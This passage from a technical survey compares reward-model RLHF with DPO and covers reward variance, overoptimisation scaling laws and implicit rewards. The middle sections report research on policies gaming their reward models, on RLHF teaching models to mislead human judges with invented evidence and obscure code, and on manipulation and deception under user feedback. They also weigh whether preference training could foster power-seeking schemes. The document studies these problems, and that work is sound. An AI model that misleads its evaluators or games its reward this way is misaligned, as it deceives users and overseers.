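| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

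Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models and sometimes fell.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. A measure that averages variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward functions, one of which was built to have high accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five which matters more.

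A simple formula explains why both should matter. When the KL penalty is strong, the optimal policy's average quality exceeds the reference model's by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,q) = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_q}{\beta},$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_q$ are the standard deviations of the score and the true quality over the reference model's answers, and $\rho$ is their correlation. A reward model needs both a wide spread and a high correlation with quality. The policy also needs to write answers of varying quality. Shapira and colleagues use the same covariance for sycophancy, with agreement in place of quality.

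Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies and wasn't always the most accurate. Scores from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model had the highest variance for every policy and rose the most during training. But because that model was inaccurate, it didn't raise the true reward more than the others did.

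### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with a worse policy after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark for reward models and tests how well its scores predict their usefulness in best-of-16 sampling and PPO. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models used for best-of-16 sampling from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The score was much less predictive when 17 reward models were used to train the same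 policy by PPO. It could be used to identify the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with the DPO-trained version of the same model.

The exceptions were reward models whose origins differed from the policy's. Some of the highest-scoring ones started from Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than from a Tülu checkpoint, and the policies trained with them did clearly worse. Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tülu policy descend from the same pretrained model, so sharing a base model was not enough to prevent the drop. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the finished reward model.

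They did not explain why lineage matters. A reward model from another lineage may give this policy's answers more similar scores, or rank them less accurately. Measuring the spread of scores and the accuracy on the policy's own answers would test this. Lineage can't be the only factor, because some of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues used taught the Pythia policies better than others, though none was based on Pythia.

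Always matching the reward model's lineage to the policy's can also mean passing up a better base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that replacing the usual Llama 3 base with the best model of similar size improved reward-model performance by 3 to 14 percent. It also found that starting from a model that had been through the usual alignment steps after SFT reduced performance by 3 to 5 percent. That favours starting the reward model from an SFT checkpoint, which is often where the policy starts too.

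A larger spread of scores isn't always better either. Part of RewardBench 2 consists of questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" has high variance on this prompt, but reinforcement learning would only teach the policy to answer "red". The benchmark therefore checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

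The most recent evidence concerns judges that give a verdict instead of a score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of short stories. One version of each judge reasoned before its verdict and the other answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the judges labelled a policy's fresh answers for online DPO, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with that lead wins about two thirds of the comparisons.

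Extra training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. In one experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy taught a policy better than a later checkpoint of the same judge with 82.3 percent. Reward variance can't directly explain these results, because a verdict has no magnitude. The judges may instead have differed in how reliable they were on stories unlike their training data.

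Another possible explanation is that the reference judge that rated the policies shared some preferences with the quick judges, since it was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that also answered at once. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the policies taught by the quick judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The quick and reasoning judges also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

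### When a policy gets too good at pleasing its judge

As training moves the policy away from the kinds of answers that the reward model learned from, the scores can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true reward came from a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled the data for smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and these then guided a policy. With $d$ as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain in true reward followed

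$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta_o d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta_o \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta_o$ the damage from pushing it further. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model, and $\beta_o$ is not the KL penalty. For best-of-N sampling, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta_o$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta_o$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_o = 0.25$, the peak is one unit high and occurs at a KL divergence of 4, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Halving $\beta_o$ doubles the height and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 16, equivalent to choosing the best of about 24 million answers.

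Optimizing a policy against a larger reward model did less damage and reached a higher peak. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. The policy's size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

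Random error accounts for some of the shortfall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent error, both following a bell curve. On average, the share of an increase in score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error. If the quality of the policy's answers has a standard deviation of two and the error one, 80 percent of the increase is real. If the policy improves until its answers differ in quality by only half a unit, while the judge's errors stay the same, the share drops to 20 percent. The scores may still have a healthy variance, but most of it is now error. A policy can outgrow its judge in this way without exploiting any particular flaw.

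This kind of error slows improvement, but true quality falls only if the reward model makes larger or more systematic mistakes on the unusual answers that training favours, such as increasingly elaborate apologies to the professor.

Raychev and colleagues found a larger effect of policy size, but only with the reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still improving near the end of training, at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. With the judge that answered immediately, larger policies did better, and the 8-billion-parameter policy was still near its best at step 450. A policy can therefore keep learning from a judge half its size. Increasing the judge's size also helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

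This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton located the peaks by KL divergence, whereas Raychev and colleagues located them by training step. A larger policy may move further per step, so comparing the divergences at the peaks would show whether larger policies tolerate less optimisation.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the formula used for reinforcement learning and fitted it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

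How much optimisation a reward model can support also depends on how many comparisons it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat post-training as picking the best from a large pool of answers whose rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain cannot exceed

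$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers in the pool that are relevant to a given prompt. The data set a limit because $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different answers, and the comparisons reveal nothing about the rest. If $p$ is 1 percent, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.3\,\sigma$, and any divergence beyond 5.3 cannot raise this limit. A million comparisons raise the limit only to $4.5\,\sigma$.

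Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gain, though $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so they don't capture errors that appear only when the policy starts writing new kinds of answers.

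### What fresh comparisons repair

Aouad and colleagues derive their limit by assuming that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. In practice, developers can collect new comparisons after each round of training, using the answers the policy now writes. Suppose the policy has learned that inventing a bereavement raises its emails' scores. In the next round, labellers can compare emails with and without the invention, and the new reward model can learn to give lower scores to emails that contain it.

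*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole RLHF process four times. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the preferences in place of humans. In each round, the current policy generated new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round and the true reward rose, but most methods gained little after the third round and none eliminated over-optimisation.

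Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. One likely reason is that an improved policy no longer writes blunt replies, so the reward model can't learn from new pairs alone that such replies are bad. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in each round was safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. But restarting also limited how far the policy could improve.

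The labels in this experiment came from the same model that defined the true reward, so they were correct by definition. New comparisons can fix a reward model that mispredicts its labellers' preferences, but if the labellers can't tell that the bereavement is invented, more labels would only reinforce the mistake.

### When people are the weaker judge

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that both human labellers and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. If reinforcement learning rewards whatever convinces people, a policy could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

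*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The judges could read the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs, and computing students had ten minutes to check each one. The reward for an answer came from one of two reward models, and the reward for a program depended on whether it passed the two simplest tests. The last two columns cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

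| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers judged right, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy. Afterward, the story model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

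In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which made 86 to 88 percent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The trained policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

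The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but used Llama 3.1, gave both models the full story and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF. When they cut the story again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must also have made a difference. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

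In their reply, published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They withheld the story from the reward model because real labellers often lack the time to check a long source, and they point out that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. But the original paper doesn't mention either restriction and presents the result as a consequence of standard practice.

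The human judgements still show that people had more trouble spotting these models' errors after RLHF. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least for the story task. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the prompts, and the critics would be surprised if the cuts explained most of the result. The two studies suggest that the judge's access to evidence matters a lot. A policy that can find the right answer gains less by bluffing if its judge can check that answer.

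The critics also distinguish paid annotators from users, who may reward a model for telling them what they want to hear. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* reports that optimising models for user feedback reliably led to manipulation and deception in its experiments.

### Rewarding what looks better

A more general argument about preference training starts from the fact that a rater compares texts, not their consequences. Shown two business plans, the rater imagines how each would turn out and picks the more promising one, but never carries out either. If $h$ is the rater, $x$ the prompt, $y$ an answer and $\omega$ an outcome, training favours the policy that maximises

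$$\mathbb{E}_{(h,x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim h(y)}\big[U_h(\omega)\big].$$

The outcomes come from $h(y)$, the rater's expectations, not from what would really happen. A plan that only looks profitable therefore earns the same reward as one that is profitable, as long as the rater doesn't notice the flaw while reading it.

The same reasoning suggests a limit to the danger. A complicated scheme to gain power would have to develop in small steps, and preference training can reward those steps only if raters see them as progress. Raters who understand the scheme would mark it down, while those who don't can't guide the policy towards it, and the policy is very unlikely to find the whole scheme by chance. On this view, preference training encourages answers that briefly mislead the rater, but not a long-term pursuit of power.

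One reply is that the ability to scheme may come from another source, such as self-play or reinforcement learning on real outcomes. The model would then keep that ability if preference training failed to remove it. Defenders of the argument largely accept this, because their claim is about what comparisons encourage, not about whether the finished model is safe.

Another objection is that a policy might reason at length, out of the rater's sight, and then give a harmful answer unlike any the rater had seen before. The formula is of little help in that case. The defence is that raters make predictable errors, so many simpler habits would please them just as well, and training is more likely to produce one of those. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how likely the alternatives to those habits are, and a more capable policy can learn more of them.

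The reward model also complicates the argument, because it generalises from the raters' choices and may reward answers that no rater would have preferred. The raters' understanding therefore doesn't strictly limit what the policy learns. Defenders respond that an extra layer of judgement further weakens the link to real outcomes. This extra layer may make a coherent long-term scheme less likely, but it also gives the policy more errors to exploit.

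The limit disappears if developers stop relying on the rater's expectations. As answers become too complex for people to judge, developers have a reason to reward the results of running a plan or program, as they already do when they use programs to check code and mathematics. The policy can then earn a reward for a method that nobody understands.

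## When do DPO and reward-model RLHF learn different things from the same comparisons?

When a labeler prefers the polite reply to the professor over the blunt one, DPO uses that comparison to update the policy directly. The probabilities of other replies change only through shared parameters, so the effect on them depends on how the policy generalizes from this pair. In DPO, no reward model scores what the policy writes afterwards.

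In reward-model RLHF, a comparison label trains the reward model, whereas in DPO it trains the policy directly. RLHF therefore depends on the reward model to score replies it wasn't trained on, and on the policy to produce good replies often enough for the reward model to reward them. Both methods depend equally on the judgment of whoever supplied the label.

### When both methods reach the same policy

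In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO and reward-model RLHF have the same optimum under certain conditions. Both must use the same comparisons, reference model and $\beta$, and optimise perfectly. The reward model must be able to express exactly the rewards that the policy can express as implicit rewards. The policy must also be able to represent the solution that DPO would reach if it could choose from all possible policies.

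When DPO and reward-model RLHF fit the same logistic loss over the same set of reward functions, they find the same reward $r$. The best policy for $r$ has $r$ as its implicit reward, up to a constant, so reinforcement learning produces the same policy as DPO.

The theorem holds even when the comparisons are few or poorly chosen, so both methods would make the same mistakes on a small, lopsided dataset. RLHF also gains no information about people's preferences when the policy writes new replies, because a model trained on the old comparisons scores them. If the two methods produce different policies, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed.

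### What happens when one of the models is too limited

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study cases where the policy or the reward model can't represent the ideal solution. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and measure a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

The paper's main example has three answers, which we can treat as a short, a medium and a long email. The true reward is 1 for the short and long emails and 0 for the medium email. The reference model writes each a third of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A limited model responds only to length, so it always places the medium email halfway between the other two. The table shows the final policy's value.

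| What is limited | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The policy | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| The reward model | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both, with a reward model that always slightly favours long emails | 0.67 | 0.73 |

When only the policy is limited, DPO leaves it at the reference model. Comparisons of the long email with the medium one push the policy towards longer emails, and comparisons of the short email with the medium one push it equally towards shorter ones. These effects cancel, so the policy still writes the medium email, which is the bad one, a third of the time. In RLHF, the reward model learns all three scores correctly, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to avoid the medium email by writing only long emails or only short ones.

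When only the reward model is limited, the comparisons push its scores in the same conflicting directions, and it ends up giving all three emails the same score. Reinforcement learning then can't use those scores to improve the policy. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so its unrestricted policy learns to write both good emails and avoid the bad one.

If both models are limited in the same way, the methods tie again. If they are limited in different ways, either method can win. In the last row of the table, RLHF wins by luck, because a reward model with a fixed and partly wrong preference pushes the policy away from the medium email. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO. This proves that the order can reverse, but the gap in value is less than 0.00001, so it doesn't show that developers need to worry about a reversal.

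Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse the limited policy geometrically. DPO searches the implicit rewards the policy can express and picks the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. A limited policy can't fit every pair, so the frequency of each pair affects which policy DPO produces, even with unlimited labels.

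### What online DPO changes

Online DPO changes how often each pair is compared. In another example from Shi and colleagues, the true reward is 24 for the long email, 12 for the short one and zero for the medium one. The policy and the reward model both respond only to length, $\beta$ is one, and the policy can make the long email at most about 55 times as likely as the short one. DPO on a fixed, even mixture of pairs ends up writing the long email 59 percent of the time, as does RLHF. Comparisons of the short email with the medium one favor shortness, which lowers the share of long emails under both methods. In online DPO, those comparisons become rare as the policy writes more long emails, and the share of long emails rises to 87 percent.

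The comparison gives online DPO an advantage, because it receives true labels on fresh pairs while RLHF keeps the reward model trained on the original pairs. But fresh pairs don't help when the short and long emails are equally good. Online DPO then stops at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO, because labellers see no difference between the two kinds and their labels don't push the policy towards either.

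With unrestricted models and a suitable rule for sampling the pairs, online DPO follows approximately the same gradient as RLHF. The approximation gets worse as reward differences grow. In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage at the largest scale.

### Why the policy has the harder job

In practice the two models often have similar networks, but DPO gives its network a harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished email. A policy writes one token at a time, so it needs to know how promising each opening is before the rest exists. For the best policy, the value of an unfinished email $y_{0 \ldots t}$ is

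$$q^*(y_{0 \ldots t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(y_{0 \ldots t},\,s)/\beta}\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token and the value of a finished email is its reward.

The value of an opening depends on how competently the reference model would continue it. Suppose an email that opens with "Sorry" can end politely, for a reward of one, or bluntly, for a reward of zero. With $\beta = 0.25$, the opening has a value of 0.83 if the reference model ends politely half the time, but only 0.11 if it does so 1 percent of the time. The reward model does not have to represent how the reference model would continue the email. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size.

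The same difference affects how many comparisons each method needs. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token answers, in which only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. A reward model can take advantage of this sparsity, but the policy can't, because the value of the first token also depends on what tends to follow it, which may involve all $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for the reward model and at least on the order of $d/n$ for DPO.

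If five of 10,000 features matter, the bounds after 10,000 comparisons are about 0.07 for the reward model and 1 for DPO, ignoring constants. DPO's bound, $d/n$, shrinks faster as comparisons are added, and beyond about two million the bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model. The result also assumes that the training method is designed to find sparse solutions and that the second token's weights are known. It therefore shows that a large gap is possible but doesn't establish that ordinary reward-model training achieves it.

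*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached similar conclusions for linear rewards and correspondingly simple policies. RLHF's error grows with the number of reward parameters, and DPO's grows with the number of policy parameters. RLHF has the advantage when comparisons are scarce. But if the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an error that more data won't remove.

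Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true judge. To limit the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To limit the reward model, they trained only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was limited and the true judge served as the reward model. Online DPO won when the reward model was limited, whether the policy was limited or fully trainable. In a separate test on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when data were scarce. The results match the theory, but the team chose the restrictions to create these cases, so a developer can't use the results to determine which case applies to a normally trained model.

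### Does learning to judge first narrow the search?

Swamy and colleagues suggest why RLHF might outperform DPO even when the policy and reward model are equally flexible. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will therefore learn a fairly simple reward function, and reinforcement learning will return a policy that is optimal for it. In effect, RLHF searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while DPO searches all policies.

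A maze illustrates the difference. A reward model that judges routes only has to learn that those reaching the exit without passing through a wall are better than all others. A policy trained directly on the comparisons, as in DPO, has to learn which direction is best in every cell, so it needs comparisons that cover the whole maze.

To test the explanation, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts in two ways. The first was ordinary DPO on human comparisons. For the second, they trained a reward model of the same size on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. The win rates below come from the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in which GPT-4o compared the models'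 summaries with human ones.

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes | 52.2% | not tested |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model improved both policies without any new human labels. Online DPO also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise, so GPT-4o's particular preferences don't fully explain the gap.

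The team then tested rival explanations, including that the policy had merely benefited from more samples. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online DPO raised the two win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points. This rules out a benefit that keeps growing with more samples, though the first batch could already have supplied most of the benefit.

Online DPO's advantage also didn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data. When Swamy and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with pairs written by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO still raised the DPO model's win rate from 56.8 to 65.2 percent. A difference in how closely the methods stay to the reference model can't explain the results either, because both used the same form of regularisation.

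A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at picking the best of several summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. This gives some direct support to the idea that judging summaries is simple.

The more demanding tests removed the supposed advantage of judging over writing. One used two-word summaries, which should be about as simple to write as to judge. Online DPO raised the 1.4-billion-parameter DPO model's win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. The other used ROUGE-L as the true reward, which measures word overlap with a human summary that the models couldn't see. A judge would need to know each hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online DPO scored 0.352, slightly below the 0.354 of the DPO model it started from.

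Both results are consistent with the explanation, but they also have simpler interpretations. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post can't vary much, so the best may be hardly better than the worst. And a reward model can't reliably predict overlap with a text it has never seen, so its scores would be a poor training signal regardless of how hard writing is.

### Why DPO's implicit reward generalises differently

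Swamy and colleagues also measured the likelihood that each trained model assigned to held-out human choices. In the 1.4-billion-parameter models, it was 0.593 for the separate reward model and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They again argue that DPO's result is lower because a policy that is also used as a judge has to learn something as complicated as writing.

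Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that a policy can learn to rank answers correctly and still rarely write a correct one. It can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ in implicit reward while its total probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 22,000, so a policy that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right would end with at most about a 1-in-45-million chance.

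They confirmed this with a problem whose solutions are much easier to check than to find: planning a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3 percent accuracy through its implicit reward, compared with 98.0 percent for an explicit reward model. The Pythia model could not produce any valid routes. The finding rules out one part of Swamy and colleagues' account, but leaves open their claim that a simple judge narrows the search for a good policy. It also means that a DPO-trained policy can learn to judge answers well even when it still cannot write them.

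Razin and colleagues locate the difference in how the two models compute a reward. An explicit reward model takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, the hidden representation of the whole reply. If training changes only those weights, one step on a pair changes the reward of any other reply $\bar y$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar y),\; h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is one minus the probability the model gave to the label. Suppose the representation consists of courtesy and length, and $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ is $(3,1)$. A new polite reply at $(3,2)$ gains 11 units, and a new blunt one at $(0,1)$ gains one. The reward model has learned to prefer the polite reply although it may share no words with the original.

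DPO's implicit reward depends on the particular tokens in a reply. Suppose each reply is one token, and training changes the tokens' vectors but not the hidden representation of the prompt. Training on a comparison of "Sure" with "No" then does not change the gap in implicit reward between "Certainly" and "Never". In longer replies, a paraphrase of the preferred reply can lose reward, because making "Sure" more likely at the start of a sentence tends to make alternatives such as "Certainly" less likely there. Real training also changes the hidden representations, which this analysis holds fixed, so the theory needed an experimental check.

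In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original replies perfectly. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2 percent right. That is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit models favor the wrong paraphrases.

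The difference was smaller on ordinary data. The table shows accuracy averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
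| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. After training on chat, however, implicit reward models were about ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Their result qualifies an earlier finding in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) that the implicit reward consistently does worse in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

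The role of the reference model is also unsettled. Razin and colleagues found that its presence in the implicit reward didn't explain the accuracy gap. In Swamy and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models, removing it raised the likelihood from 0.526 to 0.567, more than halfway to the explicit model's 0.593. But they changed $\beta$ at the same time, and likelihood depends on a model's confidence as well as whether it ranks the answers correctly.

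The scorer's ability to recognise the same quality in different words matters most once the policy writes replies unlike those in the data. Explicit reward models also separate answers by wider margins, and the resulting higher reward variance helps reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues found that picking the best of several summaries with a DPO policy's own implicit reward improved the results, and that picking with the separate reward model improved them more.

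### How the trained models compare

DPO won some older comparisons with RLHF and lost others, and Shi and colleagues link these results to the quality of the reward model. In the original 2023 DPO experiments, DPO beat PPO when the reward model was based on GPT-2 Large and had trained for only three passes. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO in tests of safety and programming, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO with a good reward model. A perfect signal gives RLHF information that DPO's comparisons may not contain, so Xu and colleagues' result doesn't show that RLHF learns more from the same data.

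The summarisation experiments of 2025 are better controlled, because Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the same human comparisons, starting checkpoint and network size. Only the reward-model method used on-policy samples, which is part of what they wanted to test. When both methods started from SFT, the reward-model method led DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. Both methods used the DPO loss, however, so the experiments show the value of training a reward model and using it to label new on-policy samples. They don't show whether PPO, which uses the size of the reward scores as well as their order, would do better or worse.

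Shi and colleagues' experiments compare reinforcement learning with online DPO. Both methods trained on answers from the policy, but they didn't always get equally good feedback. Online DPO, as they define it, receives true preference labels on its fresh pairs, while RLHF uses the true judge in some conditions and a deliberately limited reward model in others.

In the RewardBench 2 tests, PPO with a reasonably good reward model roughly matched DPO, but those tests were designed to compare reward models, so they don't show which method learns more from the same pairs either. The clearest evidence for using a reward model therefore comes from policies of at most 2.8 billion parameters on one task, writing short summaries. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of using a reward model to be larger on tasks that need long planning, where writing a good answer is much harder than recognising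 one, but they didn't test such tasks.
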